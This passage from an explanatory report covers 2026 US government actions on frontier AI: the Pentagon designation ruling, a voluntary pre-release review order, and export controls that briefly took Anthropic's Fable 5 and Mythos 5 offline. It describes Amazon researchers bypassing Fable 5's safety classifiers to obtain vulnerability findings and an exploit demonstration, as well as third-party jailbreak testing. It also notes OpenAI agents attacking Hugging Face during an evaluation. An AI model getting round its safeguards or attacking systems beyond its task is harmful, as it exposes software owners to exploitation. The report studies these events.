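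Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing its own restrictions does not make a contractor the kind of risk the law allows the government to blacklist, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether it would cover a cloud company that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay its bills.

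On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who filed briefs in support. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

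Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought one likely here because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court grants a rehearing and changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while civilian agencies remain free to buy it.

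## The voluntary pre-release review created in June 2026

The purchasing bans on Anthropic affected what the government and its contractors could use. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a voluntary review that gave officials a role in releases to other customers. Developers can show a model to the government before any outside customer receives it, and officials can then help choose who gets it first. By early November, the government had published neither the threshold that determines which models qualify nor the framework document that explains how the review works.

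### What the order provides

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of computer systems. Trump told agencies to harden federal networks and told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of patches. Section 3 covers the review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, had 60 days, until 1 August, to set it up in consultation with White House officials and the Commerce Department.

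The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests of a model's cyber capabilities. The order defines a "covered frontier model" only as one that passes a certain threshold on this benchmark. Biden's 2023 order had used a published computing threshold, which developers could check against their own training records. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the classified process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public. Cooley also points out that the agencies must "maintain" the benchmark, presumably so that it keeps up with the technology.

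If officials published the test tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or not, making the scores less reliable. Publishing the tasks might also reveal which attack techniques the NSA considers important. But because the tasks are secret, a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model is covered and has to ask.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about who decides whether a model meets the threshold. Read literally, the Director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, and "the Federal Government" determines whether a particular model meets it. Cooley interprets the order as giving the director both decisions, as does *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis published on Mondaq.

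Trump also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can use it to ask about a model still under development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to select trusted partners for early access. Early access is partly meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. In the same order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

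Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a model before officials have finished reviewing it, without breaking any rule in the order. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after the signing, Commerce used its export-control powers against two Anthropic models.

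Trump cited no particular statute for the review, only the President's general authority under the Constitution and federal law. Biden had needed the Defense Production Act because he was compelling companies to report, but asking for cooperation requires much less legal support. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer worried about officials leaking its model has to rely on the terms of the framework or of a separate contract.

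### The 30-day window

In the order, the 30 days run back from the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", which can be much earlier than public release. Press accounts often shorten the rule to 30 days before release, as TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* does.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates this, although it came out before the order. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on 7 April and had no plan to offer it to the public, so a window tied to public release would never have begun. Under the order's wording, the government could have had access to the model from 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic began using an early version internally.

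The public can also wait far longer than 30 days after officials first get access, because the order sets no limit on the partner stage. The trusted partners wait during the review itself. A developer that plans to skip the partner stage and sell to everyone at once has no obvious date to count back from. The drafters seem to have assumed that every covered model would go to a small group first, and the word "other" suggests they regarded the government as part of that group.

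### How 90 days became 30

The administration had been considering some form of vetting since at least the spring, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, was also adding to its voluntary agreements, and announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to national-security testing.

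By late May the draft order made the review voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The White House had invited leading AI executives to a signing, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), but Trump called it off on 21 May. He said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

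Politico published the draft the next day. Trump signed the order twelve days after calling off the ceremony. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) described it as nearly identical to the draft. The two notable differences BGR found were that the window was shortened to 30 days and that the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

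The shorter window fits Trump's stated objection, although 30 days is about twice what some in the industry had wanted. Commerce's addition matters because the department includes CAISI, the agency with the most experience testing models under agreements with developers. The order gives Commerce a consulting role through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, but does not name CAISI itself. It leaves the benchmark and the threshold mainly to security agencies.

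The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the order as an important step. In a paper published the same day, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with compulsory testing.

### A hypothetical model in the review

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model to selected partners on 1 May 2027 and sell it to the public from 1 June. If it follows the order, its calendar might look like this. The August framework may settle some of the points in the last column, but the public cannot check whether it does.

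| Date in 2027 | Step | What the order provides | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer asks whether the model is covered | It can ask while the model is under development | Which office it contacts and what it has to supply |
| 15 March | The government answers that the model is covered | The NSA's threshold applies | The tests, the pass mark and the time officials may take |
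| 1 April | Officials get access | Access can start up to 30 days before the planned partner release | Whether officials receive the weights or only send requests to the model |
| April | The developer and officials choose partners | They collaborate on the selection | The criteria, and who prevails if they disagree |
| 1 May | Partners receive the model | The government's window ends | What happens if officials have found a serious problem |
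| 1 June | General availability | No provision | Whether the framework contains any condition for this step |

If the government tells the developer on 15 March that the model falls below the threshold, the developer has nothing more to do under the order. If the government finds that the model meets the threshold and the developer thinks the benchmark has overrated it, the order provides no appeal, but the developer could withdraw because the process is voluntary.

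If officials discovered on 29 April that a jailbreak defeats the model's safeguards, they would have no power under the order to stop the release on 1 May. They could ask for a delay, as they did informally over Mythos, or another agency could use whatever legal power it has. The developer would know this when deciding how to respond. The law firm writing for Mondaq concluded that participation may prove close to mandatory in practice, because refusing could bring national-security scrutiny and damage a company's reputation.

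The choice of partners gives officials another kind of influence. Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, and a company left off the list may be competing with one that is on it. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that such involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, Tom's Hardware reported. The order contains no selection criteria that would help an excluded company show it was targeted in this way.

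It is also unclear what counts as a new model. Developers change models until shortly before launch and often afterwards, and the order does not settle whether a version finished on 20 April would need its own review. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group, recommended reviewing developers instead of individual models. It argued that a system's capabilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. Officials who test the model alone in April could miss abilities that appear when a customer connects it to better tools in June. Reviewing developers would catch more of these abilities, but it would also involve the government more deeply in how companies work.

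### The framework of August 2026

The Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly returned edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. One of their requests was to continue A/B testing during development without government interference, and the White House agreed, according to Politico reporting cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In A/B testing, a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. Developers run such tests often, and a separate review of each version would slow them down considerably.

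In late July, as the framework neared completion, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. On 3 August, a White House official announced that the administration had finished the framework on time but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

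Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said the framework was meant to contain a procedure for determining whether a model is covered, the terms that protect a model in government hands, and the trusted partners that would also get early access, all of which come from the order. Campus Technology added that the framework reportedly applies to proprietary models. That would exclude open-weight models, although the order makes no such exception. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way.

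The White House briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, while *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Both reports can be true if the companies commented on an earlier version and then waited to see which of their edits were kept. An official told Axios that the administration was working with many more companies than those three, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But in September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that only a few people had seen the framework and that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions.

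### The dispute over publication

The order requires the benchmark to be classified but does not require the framework to be. In August an official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, tportal reported. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the progressive Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might withhold some parts for security reasons but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. One of their arguments was that a document known only to the largest companies favours those companies.

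Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over executive power, had already requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in early September. It argued in its complaint (Protect Democracy, 2026) that the records would lose their value within weeks because new models were already going through the review. The government agreed in September to a narrower request but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

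On 30 October the government gave Protect Democracy an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from 24 May, three days after Trump called off the signing. It includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel about legal authority. The government identified this draft as its record of the legal basis for the framework.

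The remaining 28 records, 46 pages in all, are emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI developers. They name the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model and date from 25 June to 17 September. Officials were clearing partners five weeks before the framework was complete, which supports Semafor's expectation that the document would describe existing practice. OpenAI also launched GPT-5.6 in stages that summer, at the government's request. The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists sent to the National Cyber Director's office. Joint selection apparently begins with a list from the developer, which officials then check, much as the White House reviewed Anthropic's list of 111 organisations for Mythos.

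The government relied partly on the national security exemption to withhold the framework itself, and warned in its letter of "grave damage to national security" from unauthorised disclosure. That exemption protects only classified information, so its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the seven pages include details of the classified threshold or officials classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

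The index contains only one version of the framework, but this is weak evidence that officials have left it unchanged, because Protect Democracy had asked for the text completed by 1 August. In November the White House replaced National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had implemented the June order, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Cairncross had at times clashed with colleagues and industry over how to increase oversight without burdensome regulation.

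### Which developers take part

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". He did not describe the tests or their results. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the results or disclose that a review took place.

The evidence for other companies is indirect. The index refers to "AI labs" in the plural, so more than one developer has probably had a list of partners cleared. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have testing agreements with CAISI, but these do not commit them to the 30-day window or to joint selection of partners. Meta reportedly attended the August briefing, but attendance did not commit a company to anything. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefing would face a complicated choice about whether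 to opt in to a framework they could not read.

The partner records end on 17 September, so they do not cover models released from October onwards. If a developer releases a model without mentioning the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether the model went through the review.

### What a cyber-only threshold leaves out

Only cyber capabilities make a model "covered". A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground. Biden's 2023 order had included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its definition of a dual-use model, along with the ability to evade human control through deception. Biological misuse was still a concern in September 2026, when Anthropic reported that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to CBS News.

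One reason for the narrower scope is that Mythos had just demonstrated a specific danger, which the NSA has deep expertise in judging. Another is that testers can measure cyber skill fairly directly by checking whether a model breaks into a system they have set up, whereas nobody can safely test biological uplift by having volunteers make a pathogen. A general-purpose model with exceptional cyber skills is also likely to be strong in other sciences, so the threshold will probably cover many of the models that worry biologists. Officials would then have the model for up to 30 days, but the order does not direct them to test anything beyond its cyber capabilities. A specialised biology model with little ability to write exploits would not be reviewed at all.

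The order also does not provide for access while a developer uses a covered model internally, which can go on for months before it plans a release to partners. Gold reported that pressure to publish the framework grew after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July. A review that starts 30 days before partners receive a model would do little to prevent such an accident.

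CAISI could examine some of these other risks under its own agreements, since its remit includes biological weapons, but it is a small and unsettled organisation. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report published by El Comercio. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has run it since. It has stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political interference in the findings, while others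 think being closer to the President could bring the centre more money and attention.

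## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The voluntary review gave officials no power to stop a release, but on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been on the market for three days. Commerce restricted access only for foreign nationals, but by 10 p.m. that day Anthropic had cut off access to both models for all customers, including Americans.

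### The launch on 9 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Tuesday. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was generally available. When its safety classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing system, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 came without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, such as members of Project Glasswing.

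Fable 5's safety depended heavily on those classifiers. Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because Opus 4.8 was answering them. Anyone who could get past the classifiers for a wide range of cyber tasks would have access to something close to Mythos 5.

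Anthropic wrote that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one without success, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The company aimed to make such jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale, and it began keeping customer data from these models for 30 days to help with detection.

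A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that the company had told the government the launch date several times and nobody objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That was true, but Anthropic had also disclosed that risk in its launch announcement.

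### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 that week and found a way around some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously scheduled call on another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks posed to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. He also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

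Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not name them or describe what they said. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon CEO's Talks with U.S. Officials Triggered Crackdown on Anthropic Models*, attributed the decision to officials' conversations with Jassy.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it said the bypass had let through only requests of that kind. It also said that less capable models could perform the same tasks.

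Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who had advised the US government on export controls. She said in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026) that the researchers had used known flaws and flaws they had planted in code themselves. They reported no new vulnerabilities in real software. Moussouris thought officials had misread the research. Her account is useful because she had read the report, but Anthropic chose her to read it. A test on known and planted flaws also does not show how well the method would work on undiscovered ones.

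Amazon had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, sold Claude through its cloud service and belonged to Project Glasswing, so a shutdown would hurt it as an investor, a supplier and a user. But it also develops AI models that compete with Claude. The size of Amazon's investment and Jassy's warning about every company's models both count against the idea that he wanted to sabotage a rival. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, though they thought he almost certainly knew how tense relations between Anthropic and the administration were.

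Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. This implies that officials approached Amazon, but Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised the subject himself.

### The order of 12 June

The timing of Friday's events is clearest from the afternoon onwards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time the letter arrived. That evening, a software developer ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. He published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

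| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An official, speaking to Axios |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, speaking to Axios |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes with the models still online | Follows from the times above and below |
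| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| 9:01 p.m. | Fable 5 still works in Anthropic's apps | Willison |
| 9:59 p.m. | Anthropic's API rejects a request for Fable 5 | Willison |

The two sides disagree about the first half of the day. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had not previously indicated that it considered Fable 5 a national-security threat, while officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company. The two sides may be describing different calls, and neither has published a record of them.

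Bloomberg obtained a copy of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, and News Times (2026) carried Bloomberg's report. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The laws he cited allow controls on civilian technology that a hostile country's military could use for intelligence purposes. Lawyers question whether these laws cover a customer who only sends requests to a model on an American server.

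The Harvard Law Review blog identified the document as an "is-informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for specified exports, without issuing a general rule. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter, which helps explain how it could act about a day after Jassy's call.

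Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. But it did not oppose government power over releases in principle. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that two days earlier Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing of models. In its statement, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute, and that the order had not followed such a process.

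### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could have blocked most users abroad by location, but the letter also covered deemed exports, in which a foreign person receives controlled technology inside the United States. To keep serving Americans, the company would have had to distinguish them from foreign nationals in the country.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' citizenship in real time. An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Business customers' users are even harder to check, because a company's software may send requests without identifying the employee or member of the public who prompted them. Given several weeks, Anthropic might have collected identity documents or asked businesses to certify their users. But the order took effect immediately, and any answer Fable 5 gave to an unidentified user could have violated it, so the company switched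 the model off for everyone.

Mythos 5 was less of a problem because Anthropic knew which organisations had it and could have asked them to exclude foreign staff, but Anthropic suspended that model completely too. The government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, before lifting the controls, which suggests that a narrower arrangement was possible with more time and official agreement.

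Some observers believed the wider shutdown was intentional. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that export controls were the legal tool but the real goal was "to block use by everyone, Americans included".

Later reporting strongly supports him. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick phoned Amodei on 12 June at Trump's direction and told him the letter was coming. Amodei read it, realised that the models would have to go offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The account comes from one anonymous official, but one who was describing the government's own conduct and had little reason to invent an aim that went beyond the letter's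 wording. The account also fits the government's reported demand at 1 p.m. that Anthropic take the models down, with no exception for Americans.

Albergotti instead wrote in Semafor that Anthropic chose to remove the models. Legally, the company did have a choice. But if Lutnick wanted both models offline, an export control worked for that purpose because nationality was hard to check. A company with a reliable check could have obeyed the letter and kept selling to Americans, and the government would have needed another power to stop it.

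### The reasons officials gave

Lutnick's letter contained no explanation, so the public has had to rely on anonymous interviews, a presidential adviser's post on X and Kessler's testimony. The reasons in these sources differ, and some are much better supported than others.

Officials and Anthropic agree that a report of a jailbreak led to the order. On Saturday 13 June, the adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had received a warning about Fable 5, and a person close to the White House told Albergotti that the warning came from Amazon. There is good evidence that officials acted because of the jailbreak, but much weaker evidence that it was dangerous, because the government has not published an assessment to compare with those of Anthropic and Moussouris.

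Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. Asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing body. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. That leaves open whether it ran them before sending the letter, which it would have had about a day to do.

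The jailbreak also does not explain why Commerce restricted Mythos 5, whose users already had the cyber safeguards lifted and so had no need to bypass them. One official described the problem to Axios as a jailbreak of Mythos, and officials may have treated the two products as one.

Sacks wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it, and that the administration had then issued the order reluctantly. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

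Anthropic fairly clearly declined to withdraw the models voluntarily, since both sides say it argued that the finding was not serious, and the models stayed online past the deadline. The claim that it refused any fix is harder to accept. Anthropic later trained a new classifier to block the technique, during more than two weeks of work with the government. It could hardly have done that in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the models was probably the only way to meet the deadline.

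**Time to protect government systems.** An official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the national-security agencies had hardened their own systems. An official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos' level would have to go through the administration for the same reason, and that other companies' models had not reached that level. This would explain why officials wanted both models offline and singled out Anthropic. But this explanation comes only from anonymous officials, and it fits badly with Sacks's suggestion that Fable 5 could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, since a better classifier would not harden federal networks.

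Albergotti cites a single source for the suspected access by a China-linked group, who said the suspicion was part of the reason for the order. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. This appears to refer to the dispute over SK Telecom. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had also begun pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

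Given these reports, officials were probably already worried about foreign access and had export controls in mind when Jassy called. The reports do not establish that a Chinese group used the model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company. The suspicion also concerned the earlier Mythos Preview, which the letter did not cover. That model apparently stayed available, since Anthropic said its models other than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would.

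Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had earlier failed to "honor" the executive order of 2 June. The complaint is weak because agencies had not yet designed the order's voluntary review. Even if the order's 30-day window had applied to the 9 June launch, it would have opened on 10 May, more than three weeks before Trump signed the order.

Others suspected that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute, but Sacks and a White House official both denied it. One official said of Anthropic, "They screwed us," and Axios' sources blamed personality clashes and poor communication for much of the escalation. Resentment may have made officials less patient on Friday, but no document or named witness has shown that it caused the order.

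### The first effects of the shutdown

Users who asked for Fable 5 after the cut-off got an error message directing them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers lost the last ten days of a two-week period in which Anthropic had included the new model at no extra cost. The company said it had deployed Fable 5 to "hundreds of millions of people", probably the number who could have used it, since the model had been available for less than four days.

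Ordinary customers mostly lost capability in programming, research and office work, because Fable 5 had already been passing cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Glasswing's members lost more security capability because they had access to Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, though Anthropic's statement implied that they could go back to Mythos Preview.

The shutdown also cut off customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so Amazon's warning led to the removal of a product from its own platform. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, advised companies to include the sudden loss of an AI model in their business continuity plans.

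The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Axios reported that it affected the company immediately because many of its foreign-born workers needed its models for their jobs. Anthropic could check its employees' nationalities, though not its customers'. But without a licence, it could not let a foreign engineer use either model, even to work on the safeguards that had prompted the order.

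## The terms on which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned

Anthropic's two models came back in stages, starting with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. On 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company another letter. He exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. He wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments.

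The approval covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described the recipients as organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with the technology again, but not yet with the commercial version of Fable 5.

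Officials first released Mythos 5, the version without the cyber safeguards, even though a jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the order. Anthropic knew who would be using Mythos 5, which may explain the sequence. The sequence also fits the anonymous officials' explanation that the government needed time to harden its own systems, because agencies and infrastructure operators could now use Mythos 5 to look for flaws while the public waited for Fable 5.

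Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove reported that Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That could refer to the new safeguards, the company's promises, or both.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Days since the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Offline for all customers | Offline for all customers | 0 |
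| 26 June | Still offline | Approved for selected US organisations | 14 |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, but still offline | Controls lifted, with access still limited to selected US organisations | 18 |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Still limited to selected US organisations | 19 |

Customers lost Fable 5 for about eighteen and a half days. It went offline at about 10 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and was back by the time Bove's article appeared, shortly after noon on 1 July. News reports gave different figures. Bove and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* both said two weeks, which is right only for the wait until officials approved the first Mythos 5 users. Infosecurity Magazine counted 19 days until Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, but the figure is 18 unless both 12 June and 30 June are counted.

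Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API, and the company promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as possible. Until 7 July, most paying subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that date, they had to buy usage credits. This made up for only part of the introductory offer that the shutdown had cut short.

Mythos 5 returned to far fewer organisations. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other members of Project Glasswing, both American and foreign. It gave no date, and The Decoder reported the next day that access for the European Union remained unclear. Although Commerce had by then lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 as well, the remaining partners were still waiting for Anthropic and officials to reach an understanding, much as the 70 organisations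 had waited for Mythos Preview in April.

### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. Some outside evidence comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, which tested four frontier models under identical conditions in July. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held, while FAR.AI broke those of two competitors' models for under $300 each.

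How much security the fix added depends on what the jailbreak had made possible. Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one exploit demonstration. If those results are right, an attacker stopped by the new classifier could have got the same help from another model. But the tests covered only the flaws in the report, and Anthropic had an interest in the result.

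Anthropic also said researchers at CAISI had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of a government assessment, so it should be read with some caution. If it is accurate, Commerce's testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Commerce issued its order.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Users had already complained during the first release that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder. In a later post on the model's safeguards, Anthropic listed debugging and secure coding among the benign uses that its classifiers are not supposed to block.

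### How a safety margin works

Some of those false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic has its classifiers block a range of requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose also that of 10,000 requests in a day, 100 come from attackers and the other 9,900 are harmless.

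| Blocking starts at | Attacks stopped | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
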